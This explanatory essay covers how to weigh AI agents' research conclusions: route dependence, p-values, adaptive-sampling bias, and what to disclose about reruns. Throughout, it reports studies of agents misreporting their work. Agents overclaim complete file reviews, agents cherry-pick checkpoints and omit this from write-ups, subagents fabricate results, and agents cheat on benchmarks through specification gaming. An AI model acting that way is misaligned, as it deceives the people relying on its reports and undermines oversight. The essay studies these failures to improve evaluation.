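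An agent may be unable to correct for how its starting point was chosen. *Analysis of Partially Observed Networks via Exponential-family Random Network Models* (2013) notes that a researcher can ignore the route through a network if the starting points are random and each later step depends only on what the researcher has observed. If an engineer tells the agent to begin with the deployment log because of an alarm they don't mention, the choice of log is evidence about the cause, but the agent cannot properly take it into account.

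*Estimating Global Network Density from Snowball Samples* (2026) warns that treating a sample gathered by following links as if the route made no difference can also bias the results. Links tend to lead to well-connected people. Similarly, an agent that follows citations from paper to paper will tend to find widely cited papers, and shouldn't treat them as a random sample.

### Why p-values depend on the route

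The plan for when to stop collecting data cancels out of a likelihood ratio, but not out of a p-value, which agents often report. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets three heads, the third on the last toss. If they had planned to toss it 12 times, the probability of three or fewer heads from a fair coin is 7.3%. If they had planned to stop at the third head, the probability of needing 12 or more tosses is 3.3%. The tosses and the likelihood ratio are the same under both plans, but only the second result is significant at the 5% level, because a p-value also counts results that could have happened but didn't, and those depend on the plan.

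Statisticians and philosophers disagree about which approach is right. The stopping rule principle holds that the same data give the same evidence, whatever rule ended the experiment. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, defends the main argument against it, the foregone conclusions argument. According to one version, the principle lets people treat results as evidence even when they come from experiments that are very unreliable at confirming hypotheses. The 1-in-20 limit above only partly addresses this, because it applies when each explanation assigns definite probabilities to the results, and an explanation like "something is wrong with the network" doesn't.

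If an agent reports a p-value, the reader needs to know how the agent decided what to test and when to stop.

### When the reader sees only a summary

Most readers lack the whole record that the ideal investigator has and see only the agent's report on its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. A report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

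The first figure makes the reports look worse than they are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" counts once even if the agent ran them ten times. A report that listed every action would also be tedious. A reader who wants to know the route has more reason to worry that only about 5% of the claims described something the agent had not done. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it.

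A report can describe real actions and still mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that, in unfaithful reports, agents claimed broader outcomes than their actions supported. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, and filtered its output down to a line saying that 236 files had been checked in 144 milliseconds. That line is evidence that the linter ran, but not that it found no mistakes.

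Omissions matter most when whether the agent reports a result depends on what the result shows. If the agent mentions results that fit its conclusion and drops those that don't, the missing results are not missing at random, and the reader can't treat the report as a fair sample of the evidence.

### When the agent misjudges the evidence

An agent can also see the decisive evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion, as Gogleva and colleagues' agents often did. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on collections that contain misleading documents. In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer, "Rook Machining", after its searches had returned decisive records. One of them, about Rook's lateness, came up again in the ninth search. In a matching run without the misleading material, the agent found the right answer with fewer searches. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it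 isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

If the agent opened the network log but misread it, the mistake is hard for a reader to allow for, because the trajectory looks like a thorough investigation. The reader can discount the conclusion of an agent that never opened the log.

### Averages of what the agent chose to sample

Agents often summarize their findings as an average, such as the share of a database's answers that were right. If an agent decided how many answers to check based on earlier results, that average can be biased even when every check is correct.

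Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a small example that fits this case. Suppose two databases are each right half the time. An agent tests each of them once. It spends its third and last test on the one that did better, or on the first database if they tied. The first database's average then works out as follows:

- Its first answer is right (50% of the time). The agent always tests it again, and the expected average is 0.75.
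- Both databases' first answers are wrong (25%). The agent tests the first database again, and the expected average is 0.25.
- Its first answer is wrong and the other database's is right (25%). The agent never returns to it, and its average stays at 0.

The overall expected average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375, although the database is right 50% of the time. If the databases are right with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias for the first one is:

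bias = −½ × μ₁ × (1 − μ₁) × μ₂

The bias is negative because a database that does well at first by luck gets more tests, which bring its average back toward the truth, while one that does badly by luck is not tested again and keeps its low average. Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is negative under a wide range of methods that favor whatever has done well so far.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and used it to explain why people and organizations can appear averse to risk. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. An agent that gets one useless result from a source and never goes back may be making the same mistake. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the effect remains even if the learner samples the disappointing option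 less often instead of abandoning it. Most learners who follow Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's value. If their initial beliefs are well calibrated, their errors still average out to zero, so the minority who overestimate must be further off on average.

Adaptive averages can also be too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, point out that the result of Nie and colleagues applies to an option chosen in advance and measured at a fixed time. Stopping when the results look good pushes the average up. If an agent tests a database that is right half the time and stops at the first right answer, the expected average is 0.69. Reporting only the option that did best also pushes the average up. If an agent samples adaptively, stops on good results and reports only the best option, its average could be too high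 or too low.

Part of this is easy to fix when there are many runs. Shin and colleagues prove that, for an option chosen in advance, the expected number of successes equals the true rate times the expected number of tests. In the example above, the agent tests the first database 1.75 times on average and gets 0.875 right answers, which is half the number of tests. So someone combining runs should divide the total number of successes by the total number of tests. Averaging the success rates of the individual runs would give 0.4375 however many runs there were.

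### Claims that can be checked without knowing the route

How much the route matters also depends on what the agent claims. If it produces a proof, a reader or a program can check each step without knowing how many attempts failed first. If it reports that a program crashes on a certain input, someone can run the program on that input. If it quotes a network record, the engineers can check the log. One good example settles any of these claims, even if the agent found it through a strange or lucky search.

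Such a check covers only the claim itself. A proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one the user had in mind. A document may be genuine but out of date, or one of a few that disagree with hundreds of others. Checking the outage report's quotation against the deployment log would confirm that a deployment took place just before the failure, but not that it caused the failure.

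Other claims depend on what the agent didn't look at. "There are no security flaws in this code" is only as reliable as the search behind it. "Most studies find a benefit" depends on which studies the agent found and how it weighed them. "The deployment caused the outage" depends on whether the agent considered other possible causes and looked where the evidence for them would be.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied how well agents describe the extent of their searches. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's prompt, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

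By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Of the 988 reports that disclosed no gap, only 366 (37%) came from a review that covered every file. Another 409 falsely claimed a complete review, so even if all 366 also claimed one, fewer than half of such claims were true.

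The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Weaker models may both skip more files and notice less in the ones they open, which could explain some of the difference. But a reader who sees "I reviewed all the files and found no other problems" has good reason to check the trajectory.

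### The reader's calculation

The reader of the outage report sees a causal claim but not how the agent reached it. To judge how much to believe the claim, they need to know how often the agent would blame the deployment if the deployment were at fault, and how often it would blame the deployment if the network were at fault.

Suppose the agent blames the deployment in 95% of runs when the deployment is the cause, whichever log it opens first. When the network is the cause, it blames the deployment in 53.1% of runs, as in the original example. One report that blames the deployment therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.531, or about 1.8 to 1. A reader who thought the two causes equally likely beforehand should raise the probability that the deployment was at fault only from 50% to 64%, however certain the report sounds.

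Five independent runs that all blame the deployment are much stronger evidence:

(0.95 / 0.531)⁵ ≈ 18 to 1

Now suppose the reader opens the trajectories and sees that the agent started with the deployment log in all five. When the network is at fault, such runs blame the deployment 72% of the time (504 of 700), so the ratio becomes:

(0.95 / 0.72)⁵ ≈ 4 to 1

The five reports are the same as before, but they are weaker evidence because the agent was unlikely to notice a network fault in any of these runs. The runs that start with the network log are a better test because, when the network is at fault, the agent blames the deployment in only 9% of them (27 of 300).

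| First log opened | Ratio for one report | Chance that the deployment is at fault | Ratio for five agreeing reports | Chance that the deployment is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Deployment log | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Network log | 10.6 to 1 | 91% | about 130,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |

If a run starts with the network log and still concludes that the deployment was at fault, its report is about as strong as evidence as eight or nine reports with the same conclusion from runs that started with the deployment log.

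The route cancelled out of the ideal investigator's calculation, but it matters here because the reader sees only verdicts. A reader who had all the results could judge them directly, but a verdict's value as a substitute for them depends on what the agent was in a position to discover. The calculation also assumes that the agent is equally likely to start with the deployment log whatever the true cause, so the choice of log is not itself evidence.

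The 18 to 1 ratio also assumes that the agent reads the decisive record correctly whenever it finds it. If the agent misread the record half the time and blamed the deployment, it would blame the deployment in about 74% of runs where the network was at fault. The ratio for five agreeing reports would then be about 3.6 to 1.

Discarded runs are another danger. Suppose the user started six runs, five of which blamed the deployment, and showed the reader only those five. A run that does not blame the deployment has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.469, or about 0.11, so including the sixth run reduces the total from 18:1 to about 2:1. If the user had kept starting runs until five blamed the deployment, however many that took, the five reports on their own would be no evidence, because the user could have collected them whatever the cause.

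*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a check for a similar practice in AI systems that write scientific papers. An auditing model receives the finished paper with the code and logs of every experiment the system tried. It looks for cases where the paper reports only the run with the best test score.

The ratio of 130,000 to 1 is not credible, even with complete records, because it assumes that the five runs fail independently. Suppose a network fault has probability s of being a kind the agent cannot recognize, in which case the agent blames the deployment as often as it would if the deployment were the cause. Then the ratio cannot exceed 1/s, however many runs agree. If s is 5%, the limit is 20 to 1.

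### When every run makes the same mistake

The outage figures are invented, but consistent failure is common in practice. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 programming problems from SWE-Bench-Verified. In some runs, the agent submitted no change to the code.

| Model | Runs with a submitted change | Runs that solved the problem | Problems where all five runs submitted a change and none worked |
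|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

If each GPT-5 run had an independent 44% chance of success, all five runs would fail on about three of the 50 problems. All five actually failed on 19. The agent gave an answer in every run, so someone who checked only whether it finished would have seen no failures.

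In one case, a program that handles astronomical tables was silently converting some data to another type. The right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that the behavior would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task the same way in all five of its runs, so the two models agreed on an interpretation that failed the tests.

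Mehta argues that the agents generally arrived at the same wrong fix each time, because the five failed changes were much more alike than changes to unrelated problems. That comparison is rather weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same problem are likely to edit the same files and so resemble each other. GPT-5's failed changes had a textual overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were far from identical. But the models failed on some of the same problems, which supports the idea of shared traps. Eight of the problems went unsolved by every model in every run, and seven were consistent failures for at least three of the four models.

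Agreement between runs measures how strongly the agent tends to reach a conclusion. It is evidence for that conclusion only to the extent that the agent would reach it less often if it were false. Mehta tested this too, by fixing the bug before the agent started and giving it the original bug report anyway. The agent should have noticed that nothing needed fixing, but every model changed the correct code in most runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code alone 40% of the time.

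GPT-5 submitted a change in every run when there was a bug and in about 60% of runs when there wasn't. A submitted change therefore raises the odds that there was a bug by a factor of only about 1.7. This figure is rough because the test used just ten of the problems, but it suggests that an agent told to find a fault will usually report one.

Extra runs help when there is a real check. Using tests to pick a successful run out of three, when there was one, raised GPT-5's success rate from 44% to 58% and Claude's from 65% to 74%. A vote among the runs could not have corrected any of the consistent failures.

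### What a few runs can establish

Even as a measure of the agent's tendency, a handful of agreeing runs is imprecise. The conclusion share is the fraction of all possible repeated runs that would reach a given conclusion. If it is s, the chance that five independent runs all reach that conclusion is s⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives a lower bound on s at 95% confidence:

s = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

If five out of five runs blame the deployment, the reader can conclude only that the agent would do so more than 55% of the time. Ten out of ten runs would raise that bound to 74%. Showing that the share exceeds 90% takes 29 runs without an exception, and showing that it exceeds 95% takes 59. In the outage example, the true share is 53.1%, and all five runs in a set would blame the deployment about 4% of the time.

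The same reasoning applies to runs that find nothing. If each run has a probability r of finding a flaw, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so after 100 runs without a finding, r is probably below 3%. The exact bound is a little lower when n is small, at 26% instead of 30% for ten runs.

This bounds how often the agent finds the flaw, but does not show that the flaw is absent. To judge whether it is absent, the reader needs to estimate how likely the agent would be to find it if it existed. Suppose the network log initially has a 50% chance of containing a decisive record, and five runs find nothing. If each run would find an existing record 41% of the time, the chance that there is one falls to about 7%. If all the runs started with the deployment log, so that each would find the record only 20% of the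 time, the chance is still 25%. If the agent has no access to the network log, the chance stays at 50%, even after a thousand runs.

### Estimating what all the runs missed

When runs produce lists of findings instead of a single answer, the overlap between the lists gives some idea of how much is still missing. Ecologists who survey a forest several times can estimate how many species they haven't seen with the Chao2 estimator, which uses the number of species seen in exactly one survey and in exactly two. If many species turned up only once, another survey would probably find new ones, but there may be few left to find if nearly all of them turned up repeatedly.

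For m runs, let Q₁ be the number of findings that appear in exactly one run and Q₂ the number that appear in exactly two. The estimated number of findings that no run reported is:

unseen ≈ ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

Suppose ten runs on the outage report 27 different relevant facts in total, eight of them in only one run and nine in exactly two. The estimated number of relevant facts that no run found is 0.9 × 64 / 18, or about three.

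These are roughly the numbers you would expect if there were 30 facts and each run had a 20% chance of finding each one. Ten runs together would miss an average of 3.2 facts, so the estimate is right. But the formula is exact only when all the facts are equally easy to find. Otherwise its estimate tends to be too low. If there were also 20 obscure facts that each run had only a 2% chance of finding, ten runs would miss about 20 facts in total, but the estimate would rise only to about six.

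Wrong findings cause the opposite error. If each run makes a different mistake, each mistake counts as a finding that appears once, which raises the estimate. The same happens if two runs describe one fact in different words and the descriptions are counted separately. Someone has to check the findings and merge duplicates before the estimate is useful.

The estimator cannot detect a blind spot that all the runs share. Suppose the network log contains ten more facts and no run opens it. Q₁ and Q₂ don't change, so the estimate is still three, though the true number is 13. Starting another ten runs in the same way would bring the estimate closer to zero, and the search would look almost complete even though no run had opened the network log.

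## Reporting how reproducible an agent's research is

A reader can judge how far to trust a conclusion only if the report states how many runs there were, what evidence each one saw and how each one ended. Reports often leave this out. Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers too rarely state even how many runs went into a benchmark score. Calling the work "reproducible" doesn't supply this information, because the word can refer to any of four questions.

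| Question | What stays the same | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recorded run re-execute exactly? | Everything | The result really came from the recorded steps |
| Does a rerun reach the same conclusion? | Agent, prompt and available evidence | The conclusion doesn't depend on chance choices in one run |
| Does a different model or scaffold reach it? | Question and available evidence | The conclusion doesn't depend on one agent's habits |
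| Does the finding hold on new data? | The claim | The finding isn't an accident of the original evidence |

Suppose a published run wrongly blamed the deployment for the outage. Re-executing it will give the same wrong answer every time. About 53% of reruns will reach the same conclusion, and another company's agent may too, if it also starts with recent changes. A single outage provides no second dataset, but the engineers can make a new observation by restoring the previous version of the software.

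A finding can also fail an earlier test in the table and pass a later one. For example, an agent might discover a real effect in only one run out of fifty, and the effect could still appear in new data.

### What exact re-execution can confirm

The easier way to re-execute a run is to replay its record. The scaffold executes the tool calls in the model's saved replies without calling the model again. If the resulting numbers match the reported ones, they came from that code. The stricter way is to have the model generate every reply again. This requires saved search results and code like that from Thinking Machines, which makes the model's calculations independent of the batch size.

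People who use a model on a company's servers usually can't meet the stricter standard. They don't control how the server groups requests, and providers of reasoning models don't let them set the temperature, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

Results can be hard to reproduce even from ordinary published code. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to reproduce the best published results on 20 scientific benchmarks so that agents could try to improve on them. Six of their 20 results differed from the published ones by more than normal variation between runs, in each case because something about the setting had changed. On a benchmark for outlining plots of land in aerial images, they scored 69.9 rather than the published 57.2, because licensing restrictions had removed the images of five countries,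 which included the most difficult terrain.

A run can be re-executed perfectly and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

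The agents supplied code for every result and a single script to regenerate them all. Both reviewers still recommended rejection, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and rerunning the script would repeat those choices exactly.

Re-execution still helps catch invented results. In the same experiments, subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) made up or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught all five because it had been instructed to check their work.

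### Comparing reruns and changing the agent

Rabanser and colleagues propose a score for how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task. If p is the share of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. It equals 1 minus twice the chance that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails. For the outage, where 41% of runs are right, it is about 0.03. The researchers ran each task only five times, which makes the score too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half of the time would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs often split four to one or five to none by luck.

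They also compare trajectories, by the mix of actions and by their order. The 15 models they tested tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in varying order. Two runs on the outage that each search, open a log and write an answer would match perfectly on both measures, even if one opened the deployment log and the other the network log. A report on an investigation therefore also needs to compare the evidence that the runs saw.

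Kirgis and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the agent. They had two pilot runs of Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning and two main runs with it, one for each paper. They then reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This run had nearly all the same faults, including experiments too small to support their conclusions.

Running the study with a different model and scaffold gives better evidence than a rerun would have that the faults aren't peculiar to one agent. But because the researchers changed both together, they can't tell which caused any difference. For example, GPT-5.6 used up its budget in just over two days, while the Claude agents left more than half of theirs unspent. The researchers also didn't repeat either main run with identical settings, so the results don't show how much a single agent varies on these questions.

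If a second model fails to reproduce a finding, the finding may be wrong or the second model may be worse at research. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, and Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. A weaker model that misses an effect may never have run the experiment that would reveal it, so the record of its work matters as much as its conclusion.

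### What to disclose

A report should give the number of runs started, finished and discarded, with the reason for discarding each one. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, four agents each had 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve on a published result. Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to save a model that the researchers could test, so they restarted those runs. It took 32 runs to get its results on 20 benchmarks. One result took five attempts and was the best of any agent on that benchmark. Zhong and colleagues disclose all this and say the restarts probably inflate Gemini's average.

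Decisions about which runs to count can change the result. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. When this happens, a report can give the result both with and without the disputed runs.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the run they reported. Zhong and colleagues found that, for every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published result. The best improvement on each benchmark averages 13.2%, but the average over all four agents is 7.8%, and 13 of the 80 agent-benchmark pairs showed no improvement. They publish all 80 figures, so readers can work this out. Readers who saw only the best agent's result for each benchmark would expect too much from a single run.

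An agent can make the same kind of selection within one run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that matched a recent human one the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustments for training time and improvements outside the task, and Fable's method didn't help.

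Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. If an agent trains a useless method ten times and keeps the best score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. In its transcript, Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Readers therefore needed the transcripts to find out what had happened, which is a strong reason to publish complete trajectories.

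The report should also include the prompts, the versions of the model and scaffold, the budgets, and anything people did while the agent was working. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models' success rates change noticeably when the same instruction is phrased differently, so the prompts should be given word for word. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, report that they intervened to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a clearer rewrite. The fault forced the scaffold to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of the contents of its prompt each time. The researchers don't think this affected the outcome, but readers can judge for themselves because the paper reports the restarts.

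A report should give the share of runs that reached each conclusion, with an interval around that share. An interval can change how readers interpret a headline figure. For example, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments while a separate, fixed agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts, but the 95% interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be anything from slight to very large.

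The choice of measure also matters. By this measure, frontier models have doubled their efficiency about every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Sherburn keeps the eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

Finally, the report should state which evidence the runs had in common, where they diverged, and what they looked for without success. A vague statement about a failed search can easily become a false claim that there is nothing to find. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to design a way to detect when a prediction model meets unfamiliar kinds of data. It tried several signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the agent itself had noted in its final review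 that six failed attempts didn't establish the general claim. It could have listed the six attempts instead, which would have been a modest but useful result.

### A report on the outage

Here is how a short report on the outage might look. The figures are invented, like those in the original example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 12 started, 10 finished, 2 discarded (server failed before the first tool call) |
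| Reported run | Run 1, under a rule written before the runs began |
| Settings | Prompt and exact versions attached; limit of ten tool calls |
| Conclusions | Deployment 5 of 10 (95% interval 19–81%); network 4 of 10 (12–74%); undecided 1 of 10 (0–45%) |
| Evidence seen | Deployment log in 9 runs, network log in 5, record of the failing link in 4, database log in 2 |
| Where runs separated | First tool call. Of 7 runs that began with the deployment log, 5 blamed the deployment, 1 blamed the network and 1 was undecided. All 3 that began with the network log blamed the network. |
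| Searched without result | Database errors before the failure (2 runs) |
| Not examined | Power supply records (no access) |
| Re-execution | Run 1 replayed from saved replies, same answer |
| Another model | 3 runs: network 2, deployment 1 |
| New observation | Engineers restored the previous version, and the shop stayed down |
| Trajectories | All 12 attached |

Run 1 blamed the deployment, as did half of the finished runs. But all four runs that found the record of the failing link blamed the network, and none of the other six did. That makes the network the better explanation even though fewer runs blamed it, and the engineers' test supports it. A reader who saw only Run 1, or only the share of runs that reached each conclusion, would probably have blamed the deployment.

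The intervals are wide because there were only ten runs, but this hardly matters here. The engineers want to know what caused the outage, and the failing link is more informative about that than a precise estimate of how often the agent blames the deployment.

### Selective reporting when runs are cheap

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the range of results from other reasonable analyses, because a user can easily run many analyses and publish only the one they like best. One way to show this range is a specification curve, a chart of all the estimates in order of size with the choices behind each one marked underneath. They also want the exact prompts published, just like code and data.

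The report should include the whole conversation, since Bertran and colleagues found that a hint about the expected answer had little effect compared with explicit encouragement to find it. If a user made a neutral request and then sent four messages asking for a stronger result, reporting only the first message would make the prompting look neutral.

Under the proposed norm, a dishonest author can select the range of results as easily as a single result. They could start 60 runs, publish the most convenient 20, and still have a respectable-looking chart. A dated plan that states the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them makes this harder to hide, as does a full list of runs from the provider's billing records, if the author is willing to share it. Deciding which analyses count as reasonable is also difficult, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any such definition depends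 on the standards someone chooses.

The same problem affects papers written by AI. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 would be accepted 88% of the time. Conference decisions are also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

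The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, reported the total number of papers they submitted to a workshop, which was three. One scored above the threshold for acceptance. The 95% interval for the acceptance rate therefore runs from about 1% to 91%, so the result shows that acceptance was possible but is almost no help in estimating how often to expect it.

Evaluators already have the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether a task tests what it should, whether the scoring is sound and what to report. Zhong and colleagues went through it for their study. They published their code and data, described the limitations and reported the variation between runs, and they name the lack of a comparison with human researchers as their main gap. But the checklist is for benchmarks, and someone investigating a single question has no set of tasks to validate and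 needs to report the evidence seen instead. The 2021 consensus guidance on studies in which many human analysts work on the same data, which Bertran and colleagues cite, may be a closer precedent.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations could require a minimum level of consistency from an agent before putting it to work, much as the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. That would suit an agent that issues refunds, because two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer. For research it could reward the wrong thing, because an agent that wrongly blamed the deployment in every run would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that high scores don't guarantee good behavior.

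### Where reruns are worth the cost

The obvious objection to this is the expense. Ten runs on the scale that Kirgis and colleagues used could cost $30,000 for the model alone, and experts would have to spend days on each paper. Few people have the money and expert time to do that for every question.

Many claims don't need reruns, such as proofs and other results that someone can check directly. A claim about an agent's average ability may need many tasks rather than many runs of each one. For example, Zhong and colleagues gave their agents extra written guidance on generating ideas and managing experiments. With it, Claude Opus did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks and Codex did better on 12. If the guidance made no difference, a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times for Opus and about a quarter of the time for Codex. Reruns are most valuable for claims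 that depend on what the agent happened to look at, such as the cause of an outage or a statement that most studies agree.

It also helps to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose the first run blames the deployment, and the engineers want to know whether the agent would do so in about 90% of runs or only about 50%. Each further run that agrees multiplies the odds in favor of 90% by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each run that disagrees multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Starting from even odds, the engineers stop when these reach 20 to 1 either way:

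six more runs that all agree: 1.8⁶ ≈ 34 to 1 for 90%

two more runs that both disagree: 1/0.2² = 25 to 1 for 50%

On average this takes about nine further runs if the true share is 90% and about seven if it is 50%. If the engineers fixed the number of runs in advance, they would need 13 to keep the chance of either error below 5%. The first run doesn't count, because it determined which conclusion to test. If the true share is around 73%, which fits neither option, they could need many more runs, so they should also set a maximum. They must also report the stopping rule, since ordinary confidence intervals depend on it just as p-values do.

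Restarting from a recorded branch point saves more runs when early choices affect the outcome. For the outage, the engineers could repeat only the agent's first step a few hundred times, which takes one short reply each time, and learn that it opens the deployment log first 70% of the time. They could then restart seven runs from just after that choice and three from just after the agent opened the network log. The first choice accounts for about 43% of the variance in whether a run finds the decisive record, and fixing the split at seven to three removes that part. The variance of the estimated share of runs that find the record falls from 0.242/10 to 0.139/10, so ten restarted runs are as informative as about 17 ordinary ones.

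The same approach could reduce the agent time needed to study longer projects. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Researchers could run those first five hours 24 times within the 120 hours of the original deadline and see how often the agent settled on the same method. They wouldn't learn whether it would switch methods later, though in the full runs neither agent started over with a fundamentally different approach.

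### When one good run is enough

Another objection is that discovery needs only one success, even if it comes after 99 failures. The objection holds whenever someone can check the result without relying on the agent's account of it.

But the check has to be independent. When Zhong and colleagues first gave agents the original code for 12 scientific tasks, they found serious cheating on five of them, such as testing a model only on the cases where it did well. For the main study, they kept the test data away from the agents, had a separate agent do the scoring and a third inspect the trajectories. The inspectors found no misconduct in those runs. Lax inspection probably doesn't explain this, because they had caught all five earlier cases.

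When results vary by chance, the finished product needs repeated tests, but the whole investigation doesn't need to be repeated. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which Claude Fable had to speed up the training of an image classifier. The researchers ran its solution 200 times and audited the changes, which let them separate real speed gains from tricks that exploited the rules. This took far less compute than repeating the agent's research 200 times would have, and it showed whether the solution worked.

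Test data can confirm that an agent's model predicts better, but not that the agent's explanation is correct or that it has found out anything new about the science. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the improvements in their study came from standard engineering, such as adjusting learning rates or using larger models, although agents sometimes presented these as creative ideas.

One success doesn't show how the agent will do next time. If an agent finds a proof in one run out of 100, a mathematician who only wants the proof can ignore the 99 failures, but a company deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised has to consider them. The company will have to deal with failed runs too, and some of those may end in a convincing report.
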